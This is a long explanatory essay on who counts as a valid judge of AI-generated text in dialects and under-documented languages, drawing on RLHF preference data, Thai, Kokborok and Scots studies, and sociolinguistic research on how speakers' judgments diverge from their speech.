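# Who counts as a valid judge of AI output in under-documented language varieties

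## Why it is hard to judge AI text in an under-documented variety

Developers of large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, depend on people to judge whether the text a model writes is any good. Someone judging English or French can consult a dictionary, a grammar or millions of published pages. Most dialects and many small languages have few such references. The rater's own judgment is then often the only evidence of what is right, so whoever chooses the rater largely decides what counts as good writing.

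Only about 20 million of the 69 million Thai speakers, for example, have Central Thai, the national standard, as their first language. *Assessing Thai Dialect Performance in LLMs with Automatic Benchmarks and Human Evaluation* (Limkonchotiwat, Masuk and colleagues, 2025) asked models to translate into Southern Thai a short English passage about someone who gets up early to watch a buffalo race and comes home with a headache. Typhoon 1.5, a Thai model, translated the passage almost correctly but used no Southern Thai. Google's Gemini 2 used the dialect, and the annotators preferred its translation.

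Southern Thai dialect is hard to check because it has no standardized writing system. One word can have several valid spellings, so when scoring dialect the team accepted any spelling that gave the right pronunciation. An automatic score based on overlap with a reference text was little help because it gave high marks to some replies that contained no dialect. An annotator who cared mainly about meaning could also reasonably have been satisfied with Typhoon's replies. The team therefore asked annotators comparing models for two verdicts, one on the dialect and one on the answer, instead of the single verdict used in ordinary preference ratings.

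### Where people's judgments enter a model

People write example replies for a model to imitate, compare pairs of replies, write and check the items in benchmarks (the standard tests on which developers compare models), and score finished output. For a Vietnamese benchmark, *How Robust Are LLMs to Vietnamese Dialects?* (2026) recruited annotators from six dialect regions who described themselves as native speakers or long-term residents, and had them complete a trial round of rewriting and peer review. A long-term resident may have learned the dialect as an adult, or not at all. In *Towards High-Quality Machine Translation for Kokborok*, Nyalang and Debbarma (2026) had three annotators score 50 translations into Kokborok, a language of northeast India. They used two scales from 1 to 5, one for whether the meaning was preserved and one for whether the sentence was natural and grammatical.

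Of these uses, the comparison of replies probably has the widest effect. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes three steps. Developers first train a language model to follow instructions. They then collect preference pairs, which are two replies to the same prompt with a label for the one a rater preferred, and use them to train a second model, the reward model, until it tends to give the preferred replies higher scores. Finally, the language model writes new replies, the reward model scores them, and developers use the scores to train the language model to write replies that score well. No rater reads these new replies, but through the reward model, a handful of people's habits of judgment can shape an enormous amount of text.

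Preference training is now one part of a longer process, which includes training on problems with checkable answers, such as mathematics. According to Lambert, it mostly contributes style and other qualities that are hard to quantify, and a model's choice among varieties is surely one of them. Some of the preference labels come from AI systems, and Lambert notes in *Preference Data*, a chapter of the same book, that nobody outside the companies knows the balance between human and AI labels in the latest models.

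A preference label records only which of two replies was judged better, and as Lambert points out, both may be wrong. Some rating scales allow ties, but developers commonly reduce the answer to a choice of winner before training. Limkonchotiwat and colleagues instead let three native speakers of Isan, the dialect of northeastern Thailand, reject both replies. The speakers rated how the larger Typhoon model and the larger Llama 3.1 model, both open, responded to 20 prompts in Isan, and their combined verdict was to reject both replies in 19 cases. Without that option, the same raters would have produced 20 winners, and the data would not have shown that they disliked nearly all of them.

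The label also mixes several qualities. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), a large public collection of human preference labels, instructs raters to give a single score that favours the reply that follows more of the instructions or, where both replies are correct, one that is significantly clearer or better formatted. *On “Preferences” and Preference Data*, a lecture that accompanies Lambert's *RLHF Book*, adds that the score also reflects the annotator's psychology and culture and the interface they used.

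### Varieties and their documentation

A variety is any form of a language that a group shares, whether people call it a language, a dialect or a standard. The term does not rank one form above another. The standard variety is the one that schools, publishers and the state treat as correct. *Standard Language Ideology in AI-Generated Language* (Smith, Fleisig and colleagues, 2024) describes it as an abstraction that no real community speaks and that people can define only by contrast with the speech of marginalized groups. An under-documented variety has few or no grammars, dictionaries, recordings or written texts that anyone could use to check a judgment.

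Some varieties are better documented than others, and the differences do not closely follow prestige or legal status. African American English (AAE), the variety that many Black Americans speak, is heavily stigmatized, and Smith and colleagues cite research linking its use to refusals of housing. Yet researchers have written so much about AAE that people can look up a doubtful claim about it. *DiaLLM* (Painter, Srirag and colleagues, 2026) describes existing work on dialects and language models as heavily concentrated on AAE and on the mixing of languages, to the neglect of regional varieties such as Indian or Northern British English.

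Sa'idi Egyptian Arabic is only partly documented. It is the second most spoken dialect in Egypt, and dialectologists have described how the country's dialects differ in sound, grammar and vocabulary. But *Some Dialects Are More Equal Than Others* (Eida, Dolan and colleagues, 2026) reports that collections of online Egyptian Arabic represent Sa'idi poorly. It suggests one reason may be that speakers of a marginalized dialect avoid writing it online even when they have access. A developer could therefore find a description of Sa'idi but few examples of how people write it today.

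Automatic checks tend to be weakest in varieties that have little else to check against, such as Kokborok. About 1.5 million people speak it, and it is an official language of the Indian state of Tripura, alongside Bengali, but language technology for it barely exists. The best system in a 2025 translation competition scored below 7 on BLEU, a measure from 0 to 100 of overlap with a human translation, and the competition's training material came from the Bible. Nyalang and Debbarma tried to screen 24,999 machine-made sentence pairs with a standard automatic filter, which estimates whether two sentences in different languages mean the same. The average score was very low, 0.287, but when they read a selection themselves, they found the translations acceptable even at scores around 0.1. They kept every pair, because the filter's training data contained no Kokborok and its scores were a poor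 measure of quality.

### What a speaker can report

Linguists have long relied on people as their main source of evidence. An acceptability judgment is a speaker's report of whether a sentence sounds possible or natural. In *Judgment Data*, a guide to the method, Schütze and Sprouse compare it to a report of brightness or pain, which researchers have to ask for because they cannot measure the sensation directly. They consider the older term, "grammaticality judgment", misleading because speakers have no conscious access to the grammar in their minds and can report only how a sentence strikes them.

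Speakers' judgments of whether a sentence is acceptable do not always match whether it is grammatical. A sentence is grammatical if it follows the rules its speakers have in their heads, whatever a school textbook prescribes. *Acceptable Ungrammatical Sentences, Unacceptable Grammatical Sentences* (Leivada and Westergaard, 2020) gives "More people have been to Russia than I have" as a sentence that readers tend to accept although its comparison does not work. By contrast, "Dogs dogs dog dog dogs" breaks no rule of English. It has the same structure as "Cats dogs chase love fish" and means that dogs that are followed by other dogs also follow dogs. Speakers reject it anyway because so much repetition is hard to process.

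A mistaken "yes" from the only available speaker of a small language is much harder to notice than a similar mistake about English, which a linguist can check against a long record of analysis. This is a reason to ask follow-up questions, such as what the sentence means, rather than to give up on judgments. Schütze and Sprouse point out that judgments can be collected in communities that have no body of texts. They add that even a corpus as large as the web cannot settle which sentences are possible, because people write errors and many good sentences never happen to occur.

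In the recommended instructions, the linguist asks participants to imagine a friend saying the sentence and to report whether the friend would sound like a native speaker. Participants should ignore school rules and whether the sentence is true, likely or merely understandable. Preference raters, by contrast, are expected to weigh much of what these participants are told to ignore.

### Four questions in one

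"Which reply is better?" can combine at least four questions. Is the wording possible in the variety? Would speakers naturally put it that way now? Is it fitting for an assistant to say? Is the reply helpful, meaning that it deals correctly with what the user wanted?

A sentence can be grammatically possible in a dialect and still sound unnatural to its speakers. Several projects have generated dialect text from eWAVE, a catalogue of 235 grammatical features found across 77 varieties of English. *DialectLLM* (Oh, Vicinanza and colleagues, 2026) shows output from one such system, which put a question about tidying linen into "Irish" English with the words "Thou have any tips". Irish annotators called the "thou" archaic. Painter and colleagues rewarded models for producing catalogued dialect features, and the training method that optimised most aggressively for this reward did not produce the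 text that human judges found most dialectal. That comparison used one model and two native or near-native speakers per variety, so it is weak evidence by itself, but it is consistent with the Irish example. The judges were also assessing which text was more dialectal, not whether they would want it from an assistant.

The evidence on that question is stronger. Oh and colleagues asked linguists who were native speakers of each variety to mark which features people use and, separately, which a model should use. All of them rated the filler "like" (as in "I am, like, really tired") as common but said a model should avoid it. For some varieties, the linguists ruled out up to 90% of the catalogued features for a model. The team then wrote two versions of assistant replies, one with the features people use and one with only those the linguists had approved for a model, and asked other native speakers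 which they preferred as a model's reply. Averaged over six varieties, speakers preferred the restrained version in 80.65% of pairs and the fuller version in 4.23%. Preference for the restrained version ranged from 53% for Indian English to 99% for Irish English.

This result has two possible explanations. Speakers may have a sound sense of the register that suits an assistant, much as they expect a bank clerk to talk differently from a cousin. Or they may have absorbed standard-language ideology, the belief that one variety is correct and the others are lesser versions of it. The percentages fit both explanations. They do show that answering the third question does not answer the second, and a bare preference label does not record which of the two questions the rater had in mind.

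If the questions are distinct, answering them may take different people. The thesis to be tested is that a judge is valid only for a particular question and a particular community. The rival view is that judging is a general skill, so a trained linguist or a careful professional rater could judge almost anywhere.

Some early evidence supports the thesis. *Parameter-Efficient Adaptation of Large Language Models to a Low-Resource Agglutinative Language* (2026) compared scores from language models acting as judges with scores from native speakers of Bashkir, a Turkic language of Russia. The scores correlated moderately for grammar (0.46) and more weakly for coherence (0.33). The correlation for whether the text was proper Bashkir was 0.16, too low to distinguish from chance.

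A rater's community also matters. *What do we learn when we adapt to reading regional constructions?* reports an experiment in which people rated "The lawn needs mowed", a normal sentence in one regional dialect of American English. Readers placed it on the ungrammatical side of the scale, only slightly above "The lawn needs mow", which neither that dialect nor the standard allows. Prior exposure to the construction did not close the gap. These readers gave high ratings to the standard "needs to be mowed", so they would have looked like competent raters of English.

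### Accuracy and authority

A judgment of AI text is accurate if it matches how the community uses the variety. At least in principle, one can check this by recording conversations or asking more speakers. Authority, the right to decide, is a separate question because being accurate does not give someone that right.

Kokborok again shows the difference between knowing how people speak and having the authority to set a norm. Its native script, Koloma, dates from the time of the Tripura kings and is now being revived, but most digital writing and nearly all research use the Roman alphabet. Nyalang and Debbarma's system writes in the Roman alphabet for that practical reason. A rater might know exactly which sentences people in Tripura say but have no authority to decide which script a model should use. An official language body can also have the right to set a norm and still be a poor guide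 to what people say at home.

Of the four questions, the one about what is fitting for an assistant depends most on authority. Smith and colleagues argue that, for stigmatized varieties, a model that writes in the variety may stereotype its speakers or help outsiders appropriate their speech, while a model that refuses gives those speakers poorer service and helps erase the variety. They also cite a study in which AAE speakers preferred chatbots that used mainstream English. If a much larger survey confirmed this, developers would know what most AAE speakers want, but they would still have to ask whether that majority may decide for the speakers who want something else.

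## When speakers' judgments match how they speak

Researchers can compare a speaker's judgment with recordings of the same person in conversation, and the two do not always agree. Many white speakers in Philadelphia use "anymore" in positive sentences to mean roughly "nowadays", as in "Cars are sure expensive anymore." One 42-year-old woman told an interviewer that she had never heard the expression. Earlier in the same interview she had said, "Anymore, I hate to go in town anymore," and she used it again soon after.

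In *When Intuitions Fail* (1996), the sociolinguist Labov treats her as one example of a wider problem. In 1973 and 1974, his team found 12 people who used this "anymore" freely but gave entirely negative answers when asked about it. One of them, a 58-year-old builder, was so convincing that Labov accepted his answers as a true account of his grammar. Two weeks later, somebody overheard him ask a plumber, "Do you know what's a lousy show anymore?" If a developer had hired him to rate text in Philadelphia English, he would presumably have marked down a construction he used himself.

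### Judgments of African American English

Labov found a similar mismatch with "ain't". Speakers of many kinds of English use it for "isn't" or "hasn't", but as far as he knew, only AAE speakers use it for "didn't", as in "He ain't see her yesterday." In recordings from South Harlem that he and his colleagues published in 1968, members of four peer groups used "ain't" instead of "didn't" in 32% to 50% of cases.

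In 1984, students in an introductory class asked more than 200 people, mostly at the University of Pennsylvania, whether they or people they had heard could use "ain't" in nine different sentences. Black respondents accepted "ain't" for "didn't" only 40% to 50% of the time. They accepted "I ain't really wanna do that", where "ain't" stands for "don't", about as often, although Labov considered that sentence ungrammatical in every variety. Respondents of all backgrounds rejected "You better ain't do that", so the Black respondents were not simply agreeing to everything.

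This evidence is weaker than the evidence on "anymore". The students sorted respondents by race, schooling and friendships but did not record how they spoke, so nobody knows how many of the Black respondents used "ain't" for "didn't". The figures for actual use come from other people, in another city, at least 16 years earlier. Later research has also found some AAE speakers using "ain't" for "don't", though almost only before "got" or "gotta".

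The same survey covered stressed "been", which linguists write as BIN. In AAE, "She BIN married" means that she married long ago and is still married. When the linguist John Rickford asked adults in West Philadelphia in 1975 whether the woman was still married, Black residents gave the AAE interpretation in 85% of cases and white residents in 37%. In the 1984 survey, Black respondents did much worse than Rickford's, and only slightly better than white respondents who had little contact with Black people. The 23 white respondents with many Black friends or schoolmates did best.

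Labov concludes that university life had overlaid the Black students' knowledge of AAE with general American English, while the 23 white respondents were reporting what they had heard their friends say. If he is right, an attentive outsider can sometimes describe a variety better than an insider. But 23 people is a small sample, and the students who read the sentence aloud did not know the construction and had to practise its pronunciation. Poor delivery could have lowered everyone's score, though it would not explain why the white respondents with Black friends did best.

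Speakers' judgments of BIN were better at showing that the construction exists than at showing where people use it. Rickford had also ranked 14 grammatical settings for BIN by how acceptable speakers found them. Elizabeth Dayton later spent four years as a participant observer in a Black community in West Philadelphia and wrote down 490 uses. The top-ranked setting, before a past-tense verb ("I BIN mailed that"), was also by far the most common in her notes. But the settings ranked third, fourth and fifth never appeared there, and "BIN done", the second most common, ranked eleventh.

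### Why a speaker might reject a familiar form

Labov's main explanation is that people can switch to a more prestigious norm when they judge speech rather than produce it. He gives a Swedish example that involves only sounds. Speakers in the northern town of Lycksele keep four short front vowels apart in their own speech, while speakers in Stockholm have merged two of them. When researchers asked Lycksele speakers to sort artificial vowels, the speakers regularly sorted them as a Stockholm speaker would.

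A norm of this kind often works through stigma, but Labov found no stigma attached to "anymore", which white Philadelphians of every class used. He suggests that people may suppress any form they see as regional, perhaps because a non-regional equivalent such as "nowadays" comes to mind first.

Rarity may also matter, since speakers can mistake a form they seldom hear for an impossible one. But rarity cannot explain the results for "ain't", which AAE speakers use for "didn't" very often. Labov also says he cannot explain why judgments of "anymore" are so unreliable while those of "needs washed", another regional construction, seem much more reliable.

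His position is more moderate than the title of his paper suggests. He thinks that judgments are reliable for the great majority of sentences that linguists cite. He is worried because the failures are unpredictable and can reverse the facts, so a researcher who has only judgments cannot tell which to discount. A developer who has ratings in a dialect but no recordings is in the same position.

### When usage overrides a judgment

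Labov had proposed four working principles for such situations in 1975, and he restates them in the later paper:

- **Consensus:** without a reason to think otherwise, assume that any native speaker's judgments are typical of the language.
- **Experimenter:** if people disagree, do not count the judgments of those who know the theory at stake.
- **Clear case:** keep a disputed judgment only if it matches a consistent pattern somewhere in the speech community.
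- **Validity:** where people's use of the language is more consistent than their judgments, describe the use.

The consensus principle allows a project to begin with a single rater. Disagreement is a reason to doubt that rater, but the project can only find it by asking a second person. The experimenter principle also seems to bar a developer's staff from settling a dispute if they already have a view about what the model should write.

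The validity principle is the most contested, and Labov expects perhaps most linguists to disagree with it. He sees a language as what a community does, while many grammarians see it as a system in the mind that speech reflects imperfectly, so they think a slip of the tongue should not overrule a firm judgment. For someone judging AI text, the principle is convincing on whether a wording is possible and whether people would naturally use it. It cannot settle whether the wording suits an assistant, because recordings of neighbours talking do not show how they want software to address them.

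Recordings also have gaps. One researcher found only three examples of the "after" perfect, a well-known Belfast construction, in more than 720,000 words of speech. Labov adds that for little-known languages, linguists often don't know where a form could have occurred but did not, so they can't calculate how often people choose it. Linguists therefore still need speakers' judgments, and they have to work out which ones to believe.

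### The Scots Syntax Atlas

The best evidence on that problem comes from Scotland. Scots was historically a separate Germanic language but now forms a continuum with Scottish English, and many people move between the two depending on whom they are talking to. The Scots Syntax Atlas, a survey of grammar across the country, collected judgments and conversation from the same people. Jamieson, Smith and colleagues (2024), in *‘When intuitions (don’t) fail’*, used this data to test Labov's explanations.

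Between December 2015 and July 2018, the atlas team gathered over 100,000 judgments and 275 hours of speech from 530 people in 146 places. The fieldworkers were community insiders who usually recruited their own friends or relatives. Participants had grown up locally and had not spent significant time away. As a rule, they also had local parents and had not gone on to higher education. The team planned to recruit two people aged 18 to 25 and two aged 65 or over in each place.

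The sessions took place in participants' homes. The fieldworker described a situation and read out a sentence that someone might say in it, such as "I saw youse earlier on." The participant rated the sentence from 1 (very unnatural, something they "wouldn't say") to 5 (very natural, something they would "definitely say"). After about 200 sentences, the first participant asked the second the same questions. The fieldworker also recorded the two talking to each other for an hour.

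These arrangements gave people little reason to speak more formally than usual. If their judgments of a feature didn't match their speech even then, mismatches would probably be at least as common in an online rating task written by a stranger in the standard variety.

Jamieson and colleagues focused on three features. The first, "needs washed", follows the same pattern as the American "The lawn needs mowed". The second, "div", is a local form of "do". The third, negative concord, uses two negative words to express one negation, as in "I cannae see nothing", which schoolteachers condemn as a double negative. The team tested it with both "nothing" and "nowhere".

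| Sentence judged | Use in the recordings, as a share of possible cases | Participants who rated it 4 or 5 |
|---|---|---|
| "His van needs washed" | 57% (27 of 47) | 80% |
| "I div like a scone!" | 0.5% (69 of 15,166) | Typical rating 1 nationally, but 5 in the North East |
| "I cannae see nothing" | 10% (148 of 1,542) | 43% |
| "I didnae see it nowhere" | 1% (1 of 120) | 21% nationally, 56% in the North East |

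Speakers' judgments of "needs washed" closely matched their speech. People all over Scotland both accepted and used the construction, even though the whole collection contains only 47 sentences about things needing something done to them.

"Div" shows why a national average can mislead. People used it only in the North East and the Borders, and even there in only about 4% of the contexts where they could have. Participants in those two regions mostly accepted it, and participants elsewhere rejected it. Someone who hired raters from across Scotland and took the majority view would have concluded that "div" was wrong, but raters from those two regions would have given the right answer.

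Judgments of negative concord with "nothing" did not follow speech in this way. In Fife, speakers used it in 13% of possible cases and 31% of participants accepted it. In Shetland, speakers used it in only 6% of possible cases, yet 63% of participants accepted it, the highest acceptance rate in the country. In several communities in Caithness and the Highlands, the recordings contain the construction but fewer than two participants accepted it.

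This differs from what Labov observed in Philadelphia because Jamieson and colleagues compared judgments with speech by place, not by person. The participant who used the construction in a Highland village may have been the one who accepted it. Each result also depends on one test sentence. The study shows that a community's ratings can misrepresent its speech, but not how often individual participants rejected a construction they used themselves.

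### Stigma, salience and frequency

The Scottish results rule out some simple explanations. Speakers do not reject a form merely because it is uncommon. "Div" was acceptable where people used it 4% of the time, while "nothing" had mixed results at 10%. Participants also judged "div" accurately even though it is highly local, so speakers do not necessarily suppress local forms, as Labov suspected they do. They were accurate about double modals such as "might can" too, which are so rare that the recordings contain only two. Participants in the south, where both examples came from, rated double modals highly, and participants elsewhere did not.

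Stigma explains more, but only for features that speakers notice. Linguists call a feature salient if speakers are aware of it and can comment on it. "Needs washed" is not salient in Scotland, where many people who say it do not think of it as Scots. Negative concord is salient and heavily stigmatized, and earlier research in Buckie, a town in the North East, found that people used it at different rates with outsiders and with other locals.

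Buckie speakers made no such adjustment for "never" meaning "didn't", as in "I never found out about that for ages". This use is also non-standard and common throughout the English-speaking world, and grammar books disapprove of it. Yet 88% of atlas participants accepted it, more than accepted any other sentence in the survey. Disapproval seems to distort judgments mainly when speakers have learned to notice the form.

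Judgments of past-tense forms such as "I seen him" and "I done a good job" are further evidence for the role of stigma. Only 35% of older participants accepted the test sentence with "seen", compared with 56% of younger ones. For "done", the figures were 47% and 70%. Scots speakers have used such forms for at least a century, so Jamieson and colleagues attribute the gap to weakening stigma rather than a change in speech. If so, a developer who hired only older raters would see forms rejected that those raters use in conversation.

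Stigma alone does not explain why participants seemed to judge "nowhere" more accurately than "nothing", since both are the same kind of double negative. Jamieson and colleagues propose that local identity makes the difference. Speakers may defend a stigmatized local form out of pride, but they have no such motive to defend one that is used throughout the English-speaking world and widely called bad English.

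The idea is plausible, but this comparison gives it little support. The atlas recordings contain only one example of negative concord with "nowhere", so there is almost no usage to compare the judgments with. That example came from the North East, where 56% of participants accepted "nowhere", but 53% also accepted "nothing". Speakers there also used negative concord with "nothing" in 34% of possible cases, far above the national average. They may simply be more comfortable with double negatives of every kind.

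Speakers' accuracy about their own community does not extend far beyond it. In one recording, speakers from Caithness agreed that "div" was typical of Wick, a town elsewhere in the county, but people in Wick do not use it.

### What people know about sentences they reject

Speakers can know a construction in detail and still give it a low rating. In *Subject-Object Asymmetries in English Sentences with Two Negatives*, Blanchette (2016) asked 60 American adults to rate the naturalness of sentences from 1 to 7. All but one said they would not use negative concord in a sentence like "I didn't have no dessert." As expected, they gave low ratings to sentences with two negatives, but they rated those with a negative object, such as "He didn't take nobody on the trip", higher (3.53 on average) than those with a negative subject, such as "Nobody didn't help patients on that day" (2.90).

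The difference follows the grammar of varieties with negative concord, whose speakers use it much more often with objects than with subjects. To test whether sentences that begin with a negative word are just harder to read, Blanchette removed "didn't" from the sentences and asked other participants to rate them. They rated sentences with negative subjects higher than those with negative objects, so reading difficulty could not explain the original result.

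In *Micro-syntactic variation in American English Negative Concord*, Blanchette (2017) concludes from four experiments of this kind that these speakers' own grammar produces negative concord, even though they find it unacceptable and say they do not use it. This may go too far, because Americans hear negative concord in films, in songs and from their neighbours, and could have learned its pattern that way. The participants' reports that they do not use it do not settle the matter either, because people who use negative concord often do not realise it. Either way, the participants knew much more about the construction than their low ratings suggest.

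*Asymmetries in the Acceptability and Felicity of English Negative Dependencies* (2019) separates a rater's approval of a sentence from their understanding of it. Thirty participants rated the naturalness of clauses such as "the news anchor didn't warn nobody about the floods". They then rated whether a continuation made sense, given that the anchor had warned no one. The median rating was 3 out of 7 for the double negatives and 7 out of 7 for the continuations, so participants understood the sentences even though they found them unnatural.

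This shows that raters may give a sentence a low score even when they understand its wording. It doesn't show that the participants use double negatives, because people can understand sentences they wouldn't say.

### Why results from standard English may not transfer

Linguists who defend judgments have strong evidence from English. In *Assessing the reliability of textbook data in syntax*, Sprouse and Almeida (2012) tested all 469 American English data points from a popular syntax textbook on 440 people with no training in linguistics. The results agreed with at least 98% of the textbook's judgments. This suggests that linguists who rely only on their own intuition are seldom wrong about English.

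But Sprouse and Almeida compared judgments with other judgments, and Labov's complaint is that judgments can differ from speech. All 12 of his Philadelphians would have agreed that "anymore" was impossible in a positive sentence. The danger is smaller in standard English, where the prestigious norm is also the variety being tested, so a participant who falls back on what they learned at school will usually give the expected answer. In a stigmatized variety the same habit produces wrong answers, and if most raters share the habit, they will agree on those answers.

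Even in English, agreement among judges can make a rule look firmer than it is. Many linguists hold that "want to" cannot become "wanna" in a question about who should do something. Naomi Nagy and Krisjanis Karins told people a story in which a mailman and an old lady fight over some money while a policewoman and a strong man stand nearby, then asked, "Which one would you wanna help?" If the rule is right, this can only be a question about whom to help. About two thirds of the 77 people who heard "wanna" took it that way, compared with 18% of those who heard "want to". The rule is therefore real, but about a third of those who heard "wanna" didn't follow it. President George Bush also broke it in 1992 when he said, "You'll have to decide who you wanna lead this country."

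The English figures may also overstate how reliable judgments are in general. Linzen and Oseki (2018), in *The reliability of acceptability judgments across languages*, point out that many textbook examples, such as the contrast between "The bear snuffled" and "The bear snuffleds", are too obvious to fail to replicate. They chose 14 published contrasts in Hebrew and 14 in Japanese that they, as native speakers, found doubtful. They then asked 76 Hebrew speakers and 98 Japanese speakers to rate them. Half of the Hebrew contrasts and a third of the Japanese ones failed to replicate.

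Linzen and Oseki deliberately looked for weak examples, and the articles contained many more sound ones, so these figures are not overall error rates. They think the doubtful judgments were published because fewer linguists work on Hebrew and Japanese than on English, so fewer colleagues could object. Both are national languages with large literatures, so the risk is presumably greater in varieties that only one or two linguists have studied.

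### Which features a speaker can judge

People who grew up in a community and still live there are generally reliable judges of grammar that nobody has taught them to notice, most clearly "needs washed" and "never". They are also reliable judges of many local forms, including rare ones such as "div", when asked about their own community. In these cases one sensible local rater may be more useful than a large national panel.

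Local raters' rejection of a salient, stigmatized form is much weaker evidence, because a rater who says that nobody talks like that may be repeating a rule from school. Their acceptance of such a form deserves more weight because it comes despite the stigma, though the answers about "ain't" for "don't" show that people sometimes accept sentences their community does not use. The "anymore" example shows that judgments can also fail to match speech when a form has no detectable stigma.

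To apply this, a developer has to know which forms are stigmatized. Jamieson and colleagues could consult a 1984 classification of Scots features that separated the ones speakers use without noticing from the ones they condemn. Most under-documented varieties have no such list, so a developer would have to ask people which ways of speaking their teachers corrected before asking them to rate anything.

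Speakers are also unreliable at reporting how often people use a form. AAE speakers can say "She my piano teacher" or "She's my piano teacher", and "She teachin me piano" or "She's teachin me piano". In all nine data sets that Bender (2004) compiles in *On the Boundaries of Linguistic Competence*, speakers omitted "is" or "are" more often before an "-ing" verb than before a noun. Bender thinks speakers almost certainly cannot report this pattern if asked, so she tested for it indirectly. She played recordings of these sentences to 35 community college students, 11 of them AAE speakers, and asked how educated, confident or likeable the person sounded. If listeners know the pattern, a missing "is" should affect their impression more before a noun, where omitting it is less common. The results suggested this, but the sample was too small to be conclusive.

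This pattern matters for models trained to write in dialect. A model that dropped "is" wherever AAE allows it could produce sentences that are each possible in AAE, and a rater who checked them one at a time might pass them all. The text as a whole would still be unlike anything an AAE speaker would write or say, and the rater might sense that something was off but be unable to explain what.

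## Which speakers judge differently from one another

People who speak the same variety can react very differently to the same model. *Linguistic Bias in ChatGPT* (2024) asked speakers of several kinds of English to comment on ChatGPT's responses to text in their variety. One speaker of Nigerian English was "glad chatgpt is almost thinking and responding like people like me", while another felt "like I was being stereotyped a bit". They may have read different replies, so the comments don't prove that the two would disagree about the same one. But both would meet the usual requirement for raters, which is being a native speaker.

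### What "native speaker" leaves out

Linguists have criticized the term "native speaker" for decades. Thomas Paikeday called his 1985 book *The native speaker is dead!* According to *Redressing the balance in the native speaker debate*, he meant that the native speaker was obsolete as the judge of what is correct in a language. More recent critics make the practical objection that the term combines several different facts about a person.

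Cheng, Burgess and colleagues (2021), in *The Problematic Concept of Native Speaker in Psycholinguistics*, found that some researchers use "native speaker" to mean someone who learned the language early in life, some to mean someone proficient in it, and some to mean someone who identifies with it. A person can meet any one of these definitions without meeting the others. Many young Dene Tha people in Alberta, Canada, regard themselves as native speakers of their heritage language although they don't speak it fluently. In South India, some people whose first and most-used language is Malayalam feel that they can't speak any language, because they mix several. An advertisement for "native speakers" could therefore attract someone who can't judge the sentences and put off someone who can.

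Ben Rampton, whose proposal Cheng and colleagues discuss, split the idea of the native speaker into expertise (what a person knows and can do in a language) and allegiance (how far the person identifies with it). Only expertise helps a rater tell whether a sentence is possible or natural. Allegiance may affect whether other speakers accept that the rater can speak for them.

Cheng and colleagues want researchers to drop the term "native speaker" and name the facts they need about a speaker. *LLMs achieve adult human performance on higher-order theory of mind tasks* (2024), an evaluation of language models, did this by requiring that its human participants have English as their first language and use it more than any other. These criteria work well for English, but in a shrinking language they could exclude some of the best remaining speakers, who may spend most of the day using the dominant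 language.

### Central and peripheral members of a community

Even people who grew up on the same street can have measurably different grammars. In the 1960s, Labov's team recorded boys in South Central Harlem who belonged to groups they had formed without adults. The boys contemptuously called anyone outside these groups a "lame". A lame might be timid, kept at home by his parents or busy with his own interests. *The linguistic consequences of being a lame* (Labov, 1973) compares how lames and group members spoke.

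In one apartment building, 17 of the 38 boys aged 9 to 13 belonged to a group called the Thunderbirds. The team interviewed four "lames", boys from the building who weren't members, and at first hearing all four seemed to speak the same AAE as the members. One of them, Lesley, used "ain't" for "didn't" when he said the winner of a fight "ain't cry or bleed".

The Thunderbirds said "It's a policeman at the door" instead of "There's a policeman at the door" 79% of the time, and the lames 9%. In indirect questions, the Thunderbirds used "I asked him could he do it" rather than "I asked him if he could do it" 80% of the time, and the lames 20%. The difference was smaller for negative concord, which the Thunderbirds used 98% of the time and the lames 76%.

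The Jets were a larger club, so the team could make a finer comparison between core, secondary and peripheral members, whom they identified by asking each boy whom he spent time with. Labov measured how often speakers dropped "is" completely, as in "He tired", instead of shortening it to "'s", when they did not use the full form.

| Speakers | How often they dropped "is" instead of shortening it |
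|---|---|
| Core members, on two blocks | 70% and 63% |
| Secondary members, on the same blocks | 61% and 56% |
| Peripheral members | 33% |
| Lames in the same area | 36% |
| Working-class adults | 21% |

The peripheral members were boys who were older, lived further away or had other interests. They were not outcasts, and some had high status in the club.

These figures measure how people speak rather than how they judge speech, and a boy who says "There's a policeman" may know that his neighbours say "It's a policeman". Still, Labov thought lames were risky informants, and he identified two opposite errors. Their answers may drift towards the standard when a linguist questions them directly. But if they realise that the linguist is mainly interested in what makes the dialect different, they may exaggerate those differences. One researcher questioned a 14-year-old boy for about a year and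 concluded that AAE had no past tense in "-ed", but recordings of groups of speakers contradicted this. Rating tasks for dialect text make the second error more likely, because raters learn from the instructions which variety the developer wants.

Lames were also the easiest speakers for an outsider to find. Researchers who recruited through schools, recreation centres or parents met many of them, and Labov thought their detachment made them more interested in a stranger's questions.

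A committed insider can be a poor source too. Vaughn had moved to the area only the year before, but he was already one of the Jets' six best fighters and gave the clearest account of what the club stood for, so a recruiter who interviewed the Jets would probably have chosen him. Yet he used negative concord in 30 of 35 possible cases, while most of the others used it every time. He used "it" for "there" in only two of seven.

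The core members are the best evidence of AAE at its most consistent, but that doesn't mean they should judge everything. The Thunderbirds were a minority even among boys their own age in their own building, and a model that wrote like them would not sound like most people in Harlem. A developer who asks whether "speakers" would say something a certain way has to decide which speakers they mean. Labov's figures don't show that a 15-year-old club leader should have more say than his mother in how an assistant talks.

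### What one recording can miss

People don't use everything they know in one conversation, so listening to applicants before hiring them won't show a developer all they know. Rickford's *The Haves and Have Nots* (1987) describes a three-hour interview with a shopkeeping couple in Guyana, where speech ranges from a creole to something close to standard English. The wife, Mrs. P., used "ii" for "him" while telling a dramatic story about nearly dying in quicksand. Linguists ask for such stories because people caught up in them tend to stop watching how they speak.

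Later her daughter came in from the shop to ask whether a customer could have rum on credit. Mrs. P. answered in a much deeper creole and used another form, "am", for "him" six times. She used "am" nowhere else in the session, so without the interruption Rickford might have concluded that it was not part of her grammar.

An earlier study had arranged 59 Guyanese speakers on a scale by the pronouns they used in interviews, which seemed to show that some lacked forms that others had. When Rickford tried to replicate the scale using repeated recordings and direct questions about the forms, nearly all the gaps between speakers disappeared. He recommends that surveys use both methods, since recordings can miss forms that questions bring out, and people can answer questions wrongly, as recordings of "anymore" showed in Philadelphia.

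An applicant who avoids a dialect form on a call with a recruiter may therefore still know it well. The same caution applies to the Harlem comparison, because the team recorded the lames only in individual interviews and Labov warned that the adults might speak differently among friends.

### Age and emigration

Labov usually found the most consistent local speech among people aged 9 to 18. Adults have more practice in moving towards the standard, and readily do so with a stranger. An older speaker may judge by a norm that arrived after they learned to talk. One 80-year-old man from central Pennsylvania pronounced "hock" and "hawk" differently in conversation, but when asked about such pairs, he pronounced them the same and said they sounded the same.

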